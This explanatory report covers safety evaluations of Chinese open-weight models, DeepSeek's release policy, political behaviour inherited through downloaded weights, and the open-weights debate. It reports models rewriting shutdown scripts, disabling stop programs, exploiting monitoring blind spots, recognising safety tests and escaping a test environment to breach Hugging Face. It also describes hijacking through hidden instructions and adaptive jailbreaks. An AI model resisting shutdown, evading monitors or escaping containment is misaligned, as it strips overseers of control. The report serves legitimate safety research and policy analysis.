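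| Agent hijacking, known attacks | Tried 31 public attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking, tailored attacks | Used an automated system to search for attacks that worked on each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US ones |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's files.

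The wording of the requests probably explains why the first two results seem to contradict each other. The 30 hacking requests stated a harmful purpose, while the exploit tasks did not. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests more for their stated intent than for the work involved. Such a model offers little protection against an attacker who leaves out the reason for a request. But security researchers also write exploits, to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them.

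GLM-5.2 was also less skilled at this work than the best American models. It reached 21.4% of the possible steps in the exploit benchmark, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. For this part, CAISI turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability.

CAISI turned those filters back on for the safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 ran without any, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. This is a reasonable comparison of what the public can get. However, some of the American lead in biology may come from better refusal training and some from filters that Z.ai could also add to its hosted service, and the results can't separate the two.

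Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which is a good sign. But CAISI tested the model only by prompting it, and calls its results a lower bound because someone with the weights can also remove the refusals.

CAISI's test shows little sign of bias, even though CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor. The agency checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks, and it reported the model's strengths against hijacking as well as its weaknesses.

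### A model that rewrote its shutdown script

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, for a broader test of its V4 Pro model. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia ran its tests both with and without added filters. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings.

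Without filters, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the cases that Concordia AI considered relevant, compared with 12% with filters. The rates across all runs may differ.

The result is more worrying as a sign of the model's tendencies than as an immediate danger, because V4 Pro showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. Concordia AI checked the logs and found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. The model may have behaved better than it would in ordinary use, or it may have treated the script as a puzzle to solve.

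Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, also found safety problems in October when it tested what was then DeepSeek's latest model. The model had stronger controls than earlier versions, but according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), it could still turn off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and follow instructions to deceive when a task was long.

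Other parts of Concordia AI's assessment were more favourable:

- V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.
- It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory work easier for people with less knowledge.
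- It was much more likely than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still less likely than the other models.
- With filters on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

Persistent attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model did much better, lowering its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so they seem to have made up for less than half of the drop in at least one area. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that the American research group FAR.AI had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

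These results also show why a model's abilities are a poor measure of its safety. V4 Pro was less capable of causing harm than its strongest rivals, but its safeguards were weak against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

### Other tests, and models that notice them

Chinese models have done well in some outside tests. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes one in which a MiniMax model matched or beat Claude and GPT models on safety. Holistic AI, the San Francisco company that ran the test, sells tools for managing AI risk, so it had a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour MiniMax.

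China's CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, now Z.ai. According to ChinAI, it rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two presumably ranked worse. CAICT mostly left out the models' names, as it did in its hallucination tests.

More companies are now asking outsiders to test their models. Stan writes that Tencent worked with the safety firms Fangcun AI and Alice to test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. Testing before release gives the company time to fix problems or cancel the release, whereas Concordia AI published its V4 Pro results more than three months after the date of the August version.

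Models developed outside China also recognise safety tests. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for test awareness, the highest of any model in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Clement Neo, whose company Neo Research ran the evaluation, said the difference was that Western laboratories had invested heavily in research on the problem, while Chinese ones had concentrated on capability. A laboratory that copies another's safety tests without checking whether its own model recognises them could get reassuring scores that are poor evidence of safety.

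### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the first version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to help developers decide what to do with test results. Developers who follow it consider together where the model runs, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. The same model can therefore pose a small risk when offered through a monitored service and a larger one when released for download.

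The framework then uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. These divide models into three zones:

- Green: developers can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: they need stronger protections and should limit how they deploy it.
- Red: they should suspend development, deployment or both.

A model that can help with some parts of a cyberattack might cross the yellow line when it can do several difficult parts reliably, and the red line when it can carry out a devastating attack without an expert. It is hard to choose tests that show when a model has reached either line.

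Shanghai AI Laboratory used the framework to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The team couldn't rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. According to the American newsletter Import AI, both the risks studied and the findings were much like those of Western researchers.

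That was in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices in its regular monitoring of advanced models had risen severalfold.

The framework is voluntary. It became more important in December 2026, when DeepSeek used the red-line categories from version 2.0 in its release policy. Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, also tested one of DeepSeek's models for a fee. This overlap probably reflects how few Chinese organisations do such work, but it makes a second, unconnected tester more valuable.

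### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI's assessment. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it now decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model on its website and API.

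DeepSeek's risk management policy involves three kinds of test, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*. They measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well protections work. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the difference between the first two by distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

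DeepSeek then compares the model's abilities with those of the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and uses the comparison to assign the model a level in each risk area.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
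| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek sets the levels separately for each of the four dangerous areas because a model with average overall scores can still lead in one of them, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. Every model that DeepSeek wants to release openly must also be tested in all four areas without service-side filters.

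A new AI ethics committee oversees DeepSeek's AI risk management policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Members can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

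### Taking one model through the policy

In this hypothetical example, DeepSeek has finished a new model called Heron. The scores below are invented, and the real policy relies on expert judgement instead of a single scale.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Heron | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 80 | 62 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 48 | L1 |
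| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 70 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 38 | L1 |

Heron's cyber score puts it under the L2 conditions, even though it is at L1 in the other three areas. The process might then go as follows:

1. DeepSeek tests Heron with its filters on and approves it for the website and API.
2. It removes the filters and repeats the tests. Heron now helps with several attacks that the hosted version blocked.
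3. Staff estimate how much damage a criminal could do with the unfiltered model and how close this comes to the red line. They also consider the benefits, since security teams could run Heron privately to find flaws in their own systems.
4. The developers retrain Heron to refuse more of these requests, or try to remove the dangerous ability, and test it again.
5. The ethics committee approves the release, rejects it or asks for more changes. It could also suggest a phased release.
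6. If the weights come out, Heron's model card states which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish.

A cyber score of 81 would put Heron at L3. DeepSeek could then publish the weights only if it had documented a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. Otherwise it could pause the release, use a different version or offer Heron only as a hosted service.

Suppose Heron stays at 62, but a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 65 while the committee is deciding. Heron then drops to L1, although it hasn't changed, and no longer needs the committee's approval.

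A reasonable argument for this policy is that releasing a model slightly weaker than one criminals can already download should add little risk. But every laboratory can make the same argument, and each release raises the level at which the others need extra checks. The strictness of DeepSeek's policy therefore depends partly on its least cautious competitor. An extra model can also add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to modify than the one already available.

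The August version of V4 Pro would probably have been at L1 in every area. Concordia AI found its dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area, although it interfered with shutdown scripts and its safeguards failed under attack. DeepSeek would still have had to test it without filters, and could have withheld it after the ordinary assessment. But the additional conditions depend on capability, so they may not apply to a less capable model even if it behaves worse than a more capable one.

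### What is borrowed, new and left to judgement

DeepSeek took much of the policy from elsewhere. The phrase "systemic risk" and the four risk areas closely match guidance under the European Union's AI Act, although the European version also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-line categories come from the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The committee has a precedent in China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology, which call for committees of at least seven people. Safety practices can therefore spread through published frameworks and state rules, much as training methods spread through papers and code.

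The rules for open weights are more original. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy has been described as China's first frontier-risk policy specifically for open-weight releases. American frameworks have usually started with a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and then set the protections a model needs once it has that ability. These can include filters, account bans and security against theft of the weights, none of which help once a company has published the weights itself. DeepSeek addresses this by making a separate decision about downloads and testing its models without filters.

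Comparing a model with its competitors has a partial precedent in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. DeepSeek, however, uses the comparison from the beginning to decide which checks a model needs.

Tests without filters may still understate the risk, because people who download a model can also retrain it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested that version too. This takes more work than switching off a filter, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

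DeepSeek's policy shares some of the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute found in American frameworks. It has no fixed numerical limits, so experts must decide how much better one model is than another, how close a model is to a red line and how large a safety margin should be. It is clearer about who decides, since the committee must approve open releases at L2 and L3. But the committee's regular members come from inside the company, including its management and product teams, and may be reluctant to delay an important launch.

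Outsiders will also find it hard to check these decisions. DeepSeek has promised to explain each release in the model card, but *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that it has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its top models. DeepSeek could therefore release an L3 model and state that the margin was sufficient without giving anyone else a way to confirm it.

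Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will always follow their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests, and mentions recent cases in which American companies accepted delays. OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have a comparable record. The best early evidence that DeepSeek follows it would be a model that the company offers through its website but declines to release as weights, with a clear explanation of which risk led to that decision.

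## What travels with downloaded weights, and the dispute over safety norms

A developer who downloads a Chinese model gets whatever behavior its maker trained into the weights, including what the model refuses to do and how it handles Chinese politics. Some of this behavior can survive retraining abroad. In a test of four Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen, two never refused or hedged on politically sensitive questions, one refused or hedged 11% of the time, and one 36%. People disagree about whether releasing such models openly makes the world safer, and few governments have a stable way to oversee them.

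### After the download

Suppose a Japanese company builds a household-advice chatbot on a downloaded Qwen model. In the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, the company tells the model to discuss only cleaning and repairs. The company can also add its own filters and web search.

The rest comes from the weights. If Alibaba trained the model to refuse requests for help making toxic gas, the copy refuses them too, at least at first. It contains the same factual knowledge as the original and is just as likely to guess when it lacks an answer. It also answers questions about Taiwan the same way, though the company may never notice this because its customers ask about grout.

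The company can change any of this with more training, but some developers change very little. *OpenSeal*, a 2026 paper on South-East Asian models, describes how the makers of SeaLLM 3 started from Alibaba's Qwen 2 and updated only a small set of weights that they had linked to particular languages, leaving most of the weights unchanged.

The starting version matters as well. Alibaba often publishes both a pretrained base model and an instruct model, which has also had alignment training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the Qwen2.5 base model to match the instruct model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, on harmless prompts. The match carried over to all subjects except sensitive political topics about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. Alibaba therefore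 seems to have added much of the political behaviour during post-training, and a developer who starts from the base model should inherit less of it.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. A company that tunes a model for household advice should therefore retest the model's refusals instead of relying on the original developer's results.

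### Four Japanese models built on Qwen

The most direct evidence on inheritance comes from *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025). Ito and Takaguchi tested 25 models with 300 questions in Chinese about overthrowing the state, harming national security and splitting the country. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to help developers meet the government's content rules. Software searched the answers for refusals such as "I cannot answer" and reservations such as "as an AI language model".

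| Models | Number tested | Average rate of refusal or reservation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% to 67.0% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% to 35.7% |
| Meta's Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0% to 21.3% |

The averages are weak evidence by themselves. One Llama model, which nobody had trained to follow Chinese rules, refused or hedged more often than three of the four Japanese models. Some of the questions are also requests for help with something harmful, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence. A model might refuse that request because of the false information rather than the political topic.

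The wording of the answers is more convincing. One Japanese model replied that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. Another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. Ordinary caution does not easily explain these answers, which resemble those of the original Qwen models.

Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why two models lost this behaviour and two kept it. All four had gone through further pretraining on Japanese text. The study does not name the models, so readers cannot compare each one with its parent to see how much it kept.

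By July 2025, six Japanese companies had released at least 19 models based on Qwen or DeepSeek, with about 133,500 downloads in total. Some were registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency. Ito and Takaguchi advise caution with that label.

### Political refusals in copies of R1

Other researchers have also had trouble separating political refusals from ordinary safety refusals. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics and found that an OpenAI model refused about 83% of them too. Many of the prompts were requests for something harmful.

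The researchers built a better set of questions for DeepSeek-R1 from subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, dropping any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. About 10,030 of the remaining questions made R1 refuse or recite an official position. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock positive statement about China. In the rest, it refused outright. These percentages describe the form of R1's evasions but not their frequency, because the researchers kept only the questions that triggered them.

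R1 behaved this way even when people ran it on their own computers, without DeepSeek's filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on this work, adds that the behaviour passes to models distilled from R1. Some of those models were built on Meta's Llama, so buyers may not be able to tell from a model's base how the model handles Chinese politics.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from the copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. On American political topics, the two copies were nearly indistinguishable. Amazon's copy should have the same weights, so the gap may come from instructions, settings or filters in one of the two services. A buyer would need to test the copy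 it plans to use.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the political part of models' refusals. It asked ten models for help with the same activity and changed only whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the place was China. They also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese internet censorship, which often tolerated criticism but suppressed attempts to organise.

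The gap between China and other places also appeared among open-weight models, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the weights. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate trained behaviour from the effects of filters.

### Answers that steer instead of refusing

A model can follow the Chinese government's line without refusing anything. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines how models answer questions about politically sensitive images. The older Qwen2-VL-7B refused 9.0% of prompts, while Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6V-Flash refused only 0.1%, less than any non-Chinese model in the comparison. As the paper's title suggests, newer models reframe the subject instead. However, every model, Chinese or not, failed to convey the expected facts in at least 77% of its answers.

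*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) had people review four models' answers to 32 political questions in Chinese. The reviewers found state propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. Software that looks for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would count most of these as normal answers. The two Japanese models that scored 0% might therefore still have steered their users. However, Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and found that the political content had fallen considerably.

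The language of the question also affects whether a model refuses. Z.ai's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail when asked in English, including ones about Tiananmen, but refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese. Since Ito and Takaguchi asked their questions in Chinese, customers who write in Japanese may see less of the inherited behaviour than the test suggests.

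Developers have retrained R1 to answer questions it used to avoid, while keeping its reasoning ability. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that the censorship can be removed but is not "a thin detachable mask". Removing it takes deliberate work, and a company that only wants to improve the model's Japanese has little reason to do it.

### SEA-LION: new languages, same safety training

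AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, makes the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen3-32B, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). *OpenSeal* reports that the developers trained it on about 100 billion additional tokens in seven languages.

AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from May 2026, started from Qwen3.6-27B and then learned from a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, according to its Hugging Face model card. The training data covered English and languages such as Malay, Thai and Tamil, which should help with requests like one in Malay to find a four-room flat in Tampines and estimate the monthly loan payments. But the model's standard for a good answer still comes largely from Alibaba.

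AI Singapore deliberately re-aligned SEA-LION for language and culture, but warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that developers should do their own safety tuning. It also did not test how well the model resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Some of Qwen's refusals probably remain, but a company that uses the model would have to find out which ones.

AI Singapore deals with safety mainly through a separate model, SEA-Guard. Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, told Thian in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that it does this because most developers of global models do their safety tuning in English, so people can sometimes get a harmful answer by asking in another language. SEA-Guard checks for toxicity, self-harm and other problems by South-East Asian standards.

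AI Singapore can also switch to a different parent model, which can remove one company's political bias but bring other problems. It has built models on Llama, Gemma and Apertus, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a version based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger model's score on a regional language test rose from 49.30 to 63.44 after the extra training. But AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because changing it would have affected other pretrained parts of the model. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier one, so less text fits in a given number of tokens and training is less effective.

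### The case that open weights defeat safeguards

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can block users and tighten filters after release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that this approach fails once the weights are public, because nobody can recall them and users can bypass or remove the built-in safeguards. Licences are a poor substitute for these controls. For example, Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for that purpose.

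Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions would help. He argues in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that malicious people elsewhere would get comparable abilities from models that are already free. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Hall notes that seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, so rules for American developers alone would not cover many of the models people use.

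This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that included China. The case for restriction would suffer more if open weights added little to what attackers can already do. There is some evidence of this for software flaws, since researchers without such a model can already find many of the bugs that Anthropic's Mythos finds, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Open weights may add more for biological weapons, or for attackers with little expertise.

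Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they did not find this reassuring while the models' abilities were rising so fast. That is reasonable, but it makes their position hard to test. Several years of very capable open models without serious harm should count as some evidence against it.

### The Hugging Face attack and the case for openness

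In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. To investigate, Hugging Face first used commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, which *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) identifies as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

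Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, argues that closed models are not inherently safer. The attack came from closed American models, and the closed models' safety rules did not distinguish the attacker from the victim. But the headline overstates what GLM-5.2 did. By Wei's own account, it analysed the attack, traced abnormal behaviour and supported the emergency response, which is useful but does not amount to stopping the attack.

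GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse the company's requests, but the US government's exploit test suggests it would also have helped an attacker. The incident therefore shows that strict refusals can hinder defenders, but not that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.

Supporters of openness also want outsiders to be able to inspect models. Naseh and colleagues were able to show that R1's political behaviour was in the weights because they could download them. With a closed model, outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from training or from a filter. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A security researcher told Axios that limits on the best American models could leave defenders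 unprepared for what Chinese models will soon be able to do.

Companies can give defenders more freedom without publishing weights. OpenAI, for example, made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive in June 2026, though this evidently did not solve Hugging Face's problem a month later. If security teams could reliably get a closed model that would analyse malicious code within minutes of an attack, the incident would be a much weaker argument for open weights.

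### The case for release by capability

Özcan and colleagues take a position between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the developers can control the risks. A model that could help with a cyberattack would therefore face many more checks than a small translation model. DeepSeek's December policy applies a similar idea within one company.

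The main difficulty is getting everyone to use the same tiers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The evidence needed to sort models is also scarce, since safety results have been published for few Chinese models.

A model's tier may also depend on software that its developer never sees. Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A model that seems harmless as a chatbot might do serious damage if someone lets it use a computer and run code. If models in the lowest tier often became dangerous once outsiders added better tools, tests before release would be a poor basis for the scheme.

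### Openness as a public good

Chinese officials and companies tend to argue first for access to AI. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Premier Li Qiang promised "technology transfer and knowledge sharing", according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Alibaba's Fu Hongyu told Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that the industry should treat AI as a global public good. Spain's deputy prime minister, Yolanda Díaz, also called for open-source AI at the Wuzhen conference.

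One example of the benefits is Sunflower, which gives Ugandan farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist, built it with Qwen because Qwen handled those languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt.

Ito and Takaguchi worry more about countries like Uganda than about Japan because developers with fewer technical resources may find it harder to notice and remove inherited political content. Their concern is plausible, but they did not test any models from poorer countries, and a farming assistant may rarely need to discuss Taiwan.

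The public-good argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. It would look much weaker if Beijing used its proposed export controls to keep the strongest ones in China, or if companies released only models they no longer needed to sell.

### What governments have done

Most international steps in 2026 concerned AI in general. In July, a UN scientific panel published a preliminary report, and governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. That month, 29 countries also signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI.

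The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice includes guidance that fits open models better. It recognises that developers can't easily monitor published weights, as Özcan and colleagues explain, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on their models. In the United States, Wei writes, policymakers have proposed restricting or sanctioning the use of Chinese open models worldwide.

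World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) tries to measure how prepared countries are. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and several foreign experts. The team used public documents up to the end of August 2026 to assess 24 countries, including the US and China, on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements on the three indicators most relevant to open models:

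| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Governance of data, supply chains and the open-source ecosystem | 5 |
| Reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment | 5 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| For comparison: setting and updating standards | 16 |

Only one of the five items in the indicator behind the first figure covers rules for open models. The others cover training data, data protection, supply-chain security and investigations, so the figure does not show that exactly five countries have stable rules for open weights. The assessment also relies on published rules and records, which may give little indication of how well the arrangements work.

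The World Internet Conference report recommends phased releases based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse, along with safety tools and restrictions on use. It also suggests keeping records of how people use and redistribute open models. Hugging Face or ModelScope could record some of this, but neither can track fine-tuning on a private server.
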